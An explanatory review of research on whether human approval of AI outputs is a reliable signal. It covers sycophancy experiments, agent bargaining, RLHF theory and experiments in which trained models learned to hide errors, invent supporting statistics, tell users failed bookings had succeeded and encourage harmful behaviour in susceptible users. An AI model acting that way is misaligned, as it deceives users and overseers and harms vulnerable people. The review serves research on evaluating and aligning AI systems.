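These objections matter for AI because developers collect large numbers of quick choices between two responses and use them as a record of what people prefer. Wu tested whether people making such choices would notice if the response they picked was swapped for the other one. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 short exchanges and picked the better of two AI responses in each. After some of these choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

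Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One participant had preferred the better of two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page swapped in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The table applies the likelihood ratio to these results, assuming that people never object when they get what they chose and that the prior chance of receiving the wrong item was 20%.

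| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Share of swaps noticed | Chance of a wrong item after the person accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Photographs of faces | 13% | 18% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2010 | Jam and tea | No more than 33% | At least 14% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Answers about morality | 33% to 50% | 11% to 14% |
| Wu, 2026 | AI responses | 9% | 19% |

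Acceptance is only slightly informative in all four experiments. In Wu's experiment, knowing that a participant accepted an item lowers the chance that it was wrong only from 20% to about 18.5%, even though the participant had made the choice moments before.

Wu's figure probably overstates how often people fail to notice. The raters, which were AI models, counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had picked. Overall, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, although they had not objected to any swap. Some people also gave reasons that fitted the response they had first chosen, as if they remembered it without noticing that it was missing from the page.

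Participants may have had little preference between the two responses in many of the choices, and so little reason to notice which one they were shown afterward. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when random answers would have agreed 50% of the time.

The experiment shows that people are poor at noticing when their choice has been reversed afterwards, so asking annotators to justify their answers is not a reliable check. It does not show that the labels in existing datasets are wrong, because participants made their choice before the swap. Developers might not notice reversed labels either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a model of human preferences, the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

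AI judges had different weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could reread their earlier answer. When that answer contained only the choice and no reasons, four of the 15 models became much easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 52%. Most models also gave in when the experimenter reported their choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, with a median rate of 91% across the 13 models that Wu tested properly on this. This is sycophancy, which human users may also reward.

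Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether an annotator's answer expresses a preference at all before combining it with other people's. They place answers on a spectrum from no opinion to a genuine preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent answers had not averaged out. However, inconsistency doesn't prove that someone has no preference, since a person who finds a question difficult may also answer it differently on different days.

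### Employees whose agents bargained badly

Choosing between two paragraphs for a small payment is far from relying on an agent to spend your money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer. For one week in December 2025, the company had 69 employees let Claude, its AI model, buy and sell belongings for them, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

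Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know that the models differed or which run would count. The run that counted was one of the two with only Opus agents, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

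Opus, the stronger model, bargained better than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

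Participants then judged the results of all four runs, still without knowing which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus had made for them, by about 0.2 points out of 7, but chance could easily explain the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

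The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that the people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. The data don't establish that. Of the 28 people, 17 ranked Opus higher. If people could not tell the difference, we would expect 14, and 17 is well within the range of chance. But 17 is also consistent with people having some ability to tell. With only 28 people, the true share who would rank Opus higher could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. If it is 61%, as in this sample, a study would need roughly 170 such people to have a good chance of detecting a difference from chance.

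The fairness ratings have a different weakness. Deals rated unfair to the buyer and deals rated unfair to the seller fall on opposite sides of 4, so an average near 4 may mean either that nearly every deal seemed fair or that unfair ratings in the two directions cancelled out.

The losses were also modest. With five or six deals per person, a weaker agent would have lost its user roughly $10 to $15 through worse prices and missed a couple of trades. Some people may have noticed this and cared more about getting a book they liked. They also filled in the survey before exchanging any goods, so they were judging descriptions, and nobody carried out the deals from the mixed runs. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

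Even so, these participants could compare four outcomes without knowing which model had produced each one, whereas someone who sells a bicycle through an agent normally sees only one price. The participants' rankings were still only weakly related to how well their agents had bargained.

They could judge other things easily. One employee asked his agent to negotiate like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and he could see that it wrote all its messages that way. To judge whether it had also got him a good price, he would have needed to know what another agent would have achieved with the same seller.

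Project Deal tested weak bargaining, not whether agents understood their users' goals. A Haiku agent that sold a bicycle for too little had not misunderstood its owner. The closest example of a misread goal came from the run with only Opus agents, where one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic said the purchase showed an uncannily accurate model of his preferences, but conceded that a human probably would not have bought the same board twice. The agent judged his taste correctly but bought something he did not need, perhaps because a ten-minute interview had not covered what he already owned.

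Anthropic does not report how he rated the purchase, but anyone who knew what he owned could see it was a mistake. If the agent had instead bought him something he liked well enough and passed over something he would have liked far more, he would have had to read more than 500 listings to find out.

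## Do users approve of AI systems that serve them worse?

In Project Deal, the weaker agents got worse prices because they were less capable. An AI system can also serve its user badly by agreeing too readily. To find out whether users mind, researchers have had people use and rate more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. It is often harder to judge which version served people better, because few people can say for certain what good advice about a quarrel, for example, would have been.

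### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87% of the time. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly.

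The figure for everyday advice covers only replies that took a clear side, a median of 885 per model. The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer systems may behave differently.

Three preregistered experiments then tested how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

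The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one. All three measures use seven-point scales. Willingness to repair the relationship combines three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's behaviour.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Participant's own conflict |
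|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. 75% of those who had the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had the agreeable one. People trusted the agreeable version more and were more willing to use it again.

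In the experiment on real conflicts, users rated the agreeable version 0.46 points higher. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the effect is a modest one, about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose that half the users of the critical version approve of it. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% would approve of the agreeable version, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.26. One user's approval would therefore be weak evidence of which version she had used. But a company that compared the average ratings of 400 users of each version would almost certainly pick the agreeable one.

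In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its source higher than those who believed an AI had. But an agreeable reply changed both groups' views of the dispute by about the same amount, so rating the source lower didn't protect participants from its influence.

The evidence that the agreeable version served people worse is weaker for the real conflicts than for the imagined ones. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody established who had been in the wrong. The critical version condemned everyone, including any participants who had behaved well. The imagined conflicts had an independent verdict, although it came from a Reddit forum.

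The comparison also makes it hard to tell whether people liked the agreeable version or disliked hearing that their behaviour was immoral. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Participants' descriptions of the agreeable version come closer to showing a missed goal. They often called it objective, fair or honest, and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to either version. Someone who asked for an outside opinion and got her own back did not get what she wanted, and these descriptions suggest that she might not notice. But other participants may have wanted support, and the researchers did not ask which they were looking for.

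### A neutral adviser for comparison

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the quarrel experiments, but it did include a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a control group with no AI. People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with the neutral one. Their higher ratings can't be a reaction to condemnation, since the neutral version didn't condemn anyone.

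The evidence that these users were worse off is weaker. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic group spent no less time with others. The researchers suggest that friends and family seemed less satisfying once an AI felt almost as understanding as they did. This is plausible, but the difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

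In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version did. Part of the difference Cheng's team found may therefore have come from the critical version making people more contrite rather than the agreeable one making them more stubborn. But the outcome measures differed, so both findings could be right.

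Ibrahim's team also let 500 people talk briefly to all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

These users could tell what kind of help they were getting. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. A single helpfulness rating combines all of these, so a developer who asked separately whether the AI had told users anything useful might find that sycophancy had no advantage.

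### Four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The first had no special instructions. The second was told to put accuracy first, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. The third was told to be supportive and express any criticism very gently, and the fourth was told to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts.

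All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, but they responded differently to pressure. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different one. The table shows how often each version ended with the right answer, alongside results from two separate studies with people.

| Version | Right answers after repeated challenges | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version | Average improvement in an email |
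|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | +0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.24 |

The satisfaction ratings come from 200 people, who each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the unmodified one. The differences in the table are adjusted for other factors, so they don't exactly match the differences between these averages.

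The accuracy figures and the satisfaction ratings therefore come from different tasks. No participant saw the version they were rating abandon a correct answer on TruthfulQA, and answers in a debate about the working week can't be scored as correct or incorrect. The results show that the instructions that made the model keep its correct answers also made it less satisfying to talk to about politics. They can't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one.

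The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47. A version that disagreed just as often but more warmly might have been as popular as the others. If so, the low ratings would reflect dislike of the tone, and a developer could fix the problem without making the model less accurate.

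In the email study, another 198 people each wrote two messages, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from one of the four versions at least twice and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. People who worked with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the unmodified version. But after adjusting for the quality of the first draft, the final emails differed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The test therefore detected no loss for people with a more agreeable assistant, though Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

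The study also offers some evidence that more flattery doesn't always win more approval. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the unmodified model, which had the highest average satisfaction and trust of the four. Users may tire of agreement beyond a certain point, or the unmodified model may already have agreed with them as much as they wanted. On three tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated views about 50% of the time, it matched them 72% to 80% of the time. Its average satisfaction of 4.41 also left little room for improvement on a five-point scale.

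But this finding doesn't make approval a good guide to accuracy. The strongly sycophantic version ended with the right answer on about 9% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 60% for the unmodified model, yet users were not detectably less satisfied with it. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, someone choosing between the two by satisfaction would have had little reason to avoid the one that gave up most of its correct answers.

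### How Claude users rated risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude.ai users rated conversations they had started for their own reasons, which experiments with paid volunteers can't show. Users gave these ratings by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, make a value judgment that isn't really hers or act against her own values. AI models graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three dimensions:

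- Reality distortion. In a moderate case, Claude validates questionable beliefs. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgment distortion. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong. In a severe one, she leaves her moral judgments to it systematically.
- Action distortion. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over some significant decisions. In a severe one, she hands over many, in different parts of her life.

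Anthropic reported that severe potential was rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

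The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three dimensions, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across different topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships higher than those about code.

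A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. For example, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister and sends it unchanged might count as having handed over a significant decision. But the message may say exactly what she meant, and her thumbs-up could accurately reflect that Claude understood her. The AI grades are also approximate. Over 95% of them fell within one level of the human grade on conversations that people also graded, but one level separates a mild case from a moderate one, and that distinction decides whether a conversation counts in the comparison.

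Ratings changed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. The share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average when users seemed to have adopted a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't really their own. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it instantly. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

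The way the researchers identified these cases may explain much of why people appear to judge advice accurately once they have lived with the consequences, except when it has deceived them. The researchers could often recognise a misguided action only because the user expressed regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. Users who sent a message against their own values and never realised it would not have been counted. Similarly, a sign that a user had adopted a false belief was often a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is already a form of praise.

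The exception for false beliefs is still plausible, because waiting for consequences improves a principal's judgment only if she interprets them correctly. Someone who sends a cruel message may see its effect within the hour, but someone who confronts her colleagues because she falsely believes they are conspiring against her may take their angry reaction as proof. Some users in the study ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of false beliefs, and most of those who acted on such beliefs kept believing them.

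The ratings are also voluntary, and each applies to a whole conversation. People tend to rate exchanges that were notably good or bad, and someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. The sample can therefore show that users often approve of such exchanges, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all Claude users would approve.

### Users who notice

Some users do recognise sycophancy and resent it. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 drew a public backlash for flattering people too much. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from discussions of the problem on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025.

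Many users noticed stock phrases, such as praise for an ordinary question. Others tested the systems. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed ideas with obvious flaws, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Some asked several AI systems the same question, reworded a question to see whether ChatGPT changed its answer, or pretended to be a different person.

Each of these tests gives the user something to compare the answer with. The founder knew his idea was bad before he asked about it. A user with a real plan who doesn't know whether it is any good can't find out from an enthusiastic reply alone. She could ask a second system, but it might flatter her too. If she notices that a model opens every reply with a compliment, she has good reason to distrust its praise, but she still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong.

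The posts can't show how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for words related to it, and people who never suspected it had no reason to post. Not everyone objected, and some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought affirmation and found it helpful. If they want comfort, their approval may accurately indicate that the AI understood them, even if other users on the forum are right to worry about becoming dependent on it.

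Noshin and colleagues cite research in which sycophancy reduced trust when the AI was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. In Cheng's first experiment, sycophancy added less to participants' belief in the AI's integrity when the reply was warm and human-like. A model may therefore lose approval by flattering crudely but keep it by agreeing in a measured tone.

### Tasks where approval and outcomes diverge

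Experts can also misjudge how well an AI has served them, even when it hasn't flattered them. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. They could judge the quality of the AI's code by reading it, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

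The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR reported in 2026 that newer tools were likely speeding developers up. But it considered its new estimates unreliable, partly because some developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they valued the tools, but it doesn't show how much time the tools saved.

Novices may be unable to judge the work itself. Naveed and Fain cite *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2026), which found that sycophantic help could prevent people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. A learner who needs help because she is mistaken will see nothing to complain about if the assistant accepts her mistake.

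The benefits of personal advice can be as hard to see as the harms. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. One of them, a UK AI Security Institute trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), studied personal advice. The advice wasn't necessarily bad, and people may reasonably value a conversation that helps them only for an evening. But their approval that evening would be poor evidence that their lives had improved a month later.

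The gap is therefore most likely in tasks where honest help would disappoint the user and she can't check it independently. Examples include quarrels, where the other person isn't in the conversation, and suspicions about what other people are thinking. The evidence for a gap is weaker in short writing tasks, where all four versions produced emails of similar quality. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so their approval should be more reliable, even if they misjudge how much time they saved.

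These experiments mostly changed how readily a model disagreed with users rather than how it interpreted their goals, so they are mainly evidence that users can miss a lack of candour. To measure how often users also miss a misunderstanding, researchers would need to record each user's goals before the conversation and compare them with the model's interpretation.

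## What happens to approval once an AI is trained to win it?

The studies of sycophancy examined how people rate a finished model. Developers also use ratings earlier, to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether or not it helps the user. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

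The imaginary assistant from the Bayesian example shows how this can happen. It misread its users 20% of the time, half of those misreadings were visible, and users approved 84% of its work. Suppose a developer trains it on those ratings until it makes no visible errors. The assistant might have learned to understand the users it used to misread visibly, which would halve its misreadings to 10%. Or it might have learned to hide those errors, which would leave its misreadings at 20%. Either way, approval rises to 90%, the rate for work with no visible error, so the developer can't tell from the ratings which happened.

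A single approval now carries no information either. Users approve 90% of the time whether or not the assistant understood them, so the likelihood ratio has gone from 2/3 to 1. This is true even if the training went well, because it removed only the errors that users could see.

### What training rewards when evaluators see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about evaluators who see only part of what happened. An agent's policy is its way of behaving, and the return is the total value of what follows, by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees a record, forms a belief about what probably lies behind it, and judges the work by the return she expects given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise the return she expects instead of the true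 return.

If she judges a course of events to be better than it was, the difference is her overestimation. If she judges it to be worse, the difference is her underestimation. Averaged over everything that might happen under a given policy, this gives

judged return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose that training finds the policy with the highest judged return, and that this isn't the policy with the highest true return. The trained policy has a lower true return than the truly best policy but a judged return at least as high, so judged return minus true return must be larger for the trained policy. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must produce more overestimation than the truly best one, less underestimation, or both.

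Lang and colleagues call the first of these deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its work look better than it is. Their definition doesn't require the agent to intend this. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, so that her supervisor is well informed but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

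The following example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. An agent is setting up a user's computer and has to decide whether to install one last program, which installs successfully half the time. A successful installation is worth 10. A failure that leaves an error message is worth −6. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failure is worth −8, because the user takes longer to find out what went wrong. Skipping the program is worth 0.

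The evaluator sees only a log. If the program doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have skipped it or may have hidden a failure. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so she values a log without the program at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

| What the agent does | True return | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Judged return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the program | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
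| Installs it and shows any error | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Installs it and hides any error | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The honest installation is actually best, but training on her judgments selects the agent that hides its errors. Half of that agent's installations fail, and she values each failure at −2 when it is really worth −8, so she overestimates the agent's installations by 3 on average.

She could prevent this by being more suspicious. The agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once she thinks that more than 75% of silent logs conceal a failure. Her estimate of 25% might have been accurate before training, when the agent often skipped programs, but it is wrong afterwards because every silent log now conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average return correctly, but they call this case unrealistic.

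An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose another program always installs successfully and is worth 10 to the user. The installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent requests a detailed report, which takes up reading time worth 2 to the user. An evaluator who suspects a 40% chance that the agent skipped the job values a log without the report at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and a log with it at 10 − 2 = 8. The agent therefore learns to produce the report even though the user would be better off without it, which is called overjustification.

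The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that evaluators tend to prefer whatever they expect to be more valuable, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. It gives no estimate of how often the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best, or how much the user loses when it does. It also compares the trained agent with the best possible agent, not with the agent before training. In the installation example, an agent that used to skip the program and then learned to hide its errors raises the true return from 0 to 1 and the judged return from −2 to 4, so the user is better off, but by much less than the evaluator thinks.

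A developer might try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by building it into the learning algorithm. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their toy examples, all of which ordinary RLHF got wrong. The corrected method found the best action in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. The correction can fail because some facts never affect the evaluator's choices. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the developer can't learn from any number of her comparisons how she would value each case.

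In this theory, the evaluator knows what she wants and is mistaken only about what happened, like the woman in Lisbon. An assistant trained on travellers' ratings could learn that hotels with terraces score well without learning why people were travelling.

### An experiment with human evaluators, and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to real evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

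The reading task used two scoring systems, one a model of people's judgments about similar arguments and the other a general model of which chatbot responses people prefer. For programming, a solution scored well if it passed the two simplest tests that came with the problem. This rule was based on a pilot study in which human evaluators wrote only a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

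| Task and scoring system | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored by a model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scored by a general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. When training used the scoring model made for the reading task, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They had not become lazier, since those judging the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

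These figures set an upper limit on how informative approval could have been. Suppose half the answers in the reading task are wrong and evaluators approve every correct one, which is the most generous assumption. Before training with the general preference model, an approval would have lowered the chance that an answer was wrong from 50% to 32%. After training, it would have lowered the chance only to 41%.

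Wen and colleagues also examined what had persuaded evaluators. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests supplied with the problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the supplied tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

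Models trained on whether their answers were actually correct gave correct answers more often and misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the scoring systems rewarded, and that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make models misleading.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training on the reading task, the program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500 each. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The scoring models didn't receive the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

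In the critics' rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The critics then gave both the model and the scoring system the full stories, in the version with the general preference model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. This run also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, so restoring the text may not account for the whole improvement. When they kept those changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the score no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the sign of gaming. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but other details of the set-up also affected whether it learned to game the score.

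The equation from Lang and colleagues helps explain the original result. If the model can't see enough of the story to find the right answer, the true return can hardly rise, so any increase in approval has to come from evaluators' mistakes. If the model is given the full story, it can also win approval by being right, and in the repaired run this was evidently easier to learn.

Wen's team replied that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do it. They had withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

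The second point is partly convincing, since the study is about evaluators who have too little time. But it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should be unable to read the story, and the original paper mentions neither restriction. That paper presented the effect as emerging from standard practice, which the reading task no longer supports. The programming task is stronger evidence, because cutting affected only about 30% to 35% of its problems, although a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

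Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they repaired only one of the three versions. Whatever the reason, people did accept more wrong answers from the models Wen's team had trained. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Chandna's team also agrees that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has happened in a commercial product trained on feedback from its users. They are doubtful about feedback from paid annotators, which they regard as importantly different.

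### Paid annotators and users

Developers pay annotators to judge responses, usually to requests that somebody else wrote. Users judge responses to their own requests, typically with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their ratings cost the developer nothing, and pleasing users is also good for business.

Users and annotators each have an advantage in detecting a misread goal. Users know what they wanted, while annotators have to infer it from the same words the model saw. If a woman asks about a trip without mentioning that she is going in order to spend evenings with her ageing father, an annotator may misread the request just as the model did, and reward the misreading. But annotators have no personal stake in the answer and can take time to check facts. A user does have a stake when, for example, the model tells her she was right in a quarrel, which makes her a poor judge of that answer.

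User feedback and annotator feedback also differ in how easily a model can learn to exploit them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. When the person rating the model is the user it is talking to, it can pick up clues about that person and adjust its responses to suit them. The same is true of annotators who chat with the model themselves.

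Carroll worked on both the paper by Williams and colleagues and the critique of Wen's team, so the critique comes from someone who thinks the danger is real. But it weakens one of his earlier arguments. Williams and colleagues tested no real users and cited Wen's human study as support, reasoning that if annotators could be fooled, users would be fooled more easily.

### A model that learned whom to mislead

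Williams and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, the new version talked to more users and collected more ratings.

In one task, a user asked for help booking something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted the problem, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Real users would eventually discover that they had no flight, but the training used only the rating they gave in the conversation.

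Another task imitated therapy. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Others gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when the first group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of missing them all. Average ratings don't help, because conversations with susceptible users raise the average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also detected little. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

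The team tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to prevent harmful advice in the therapy task, though it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped claiming false successes and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

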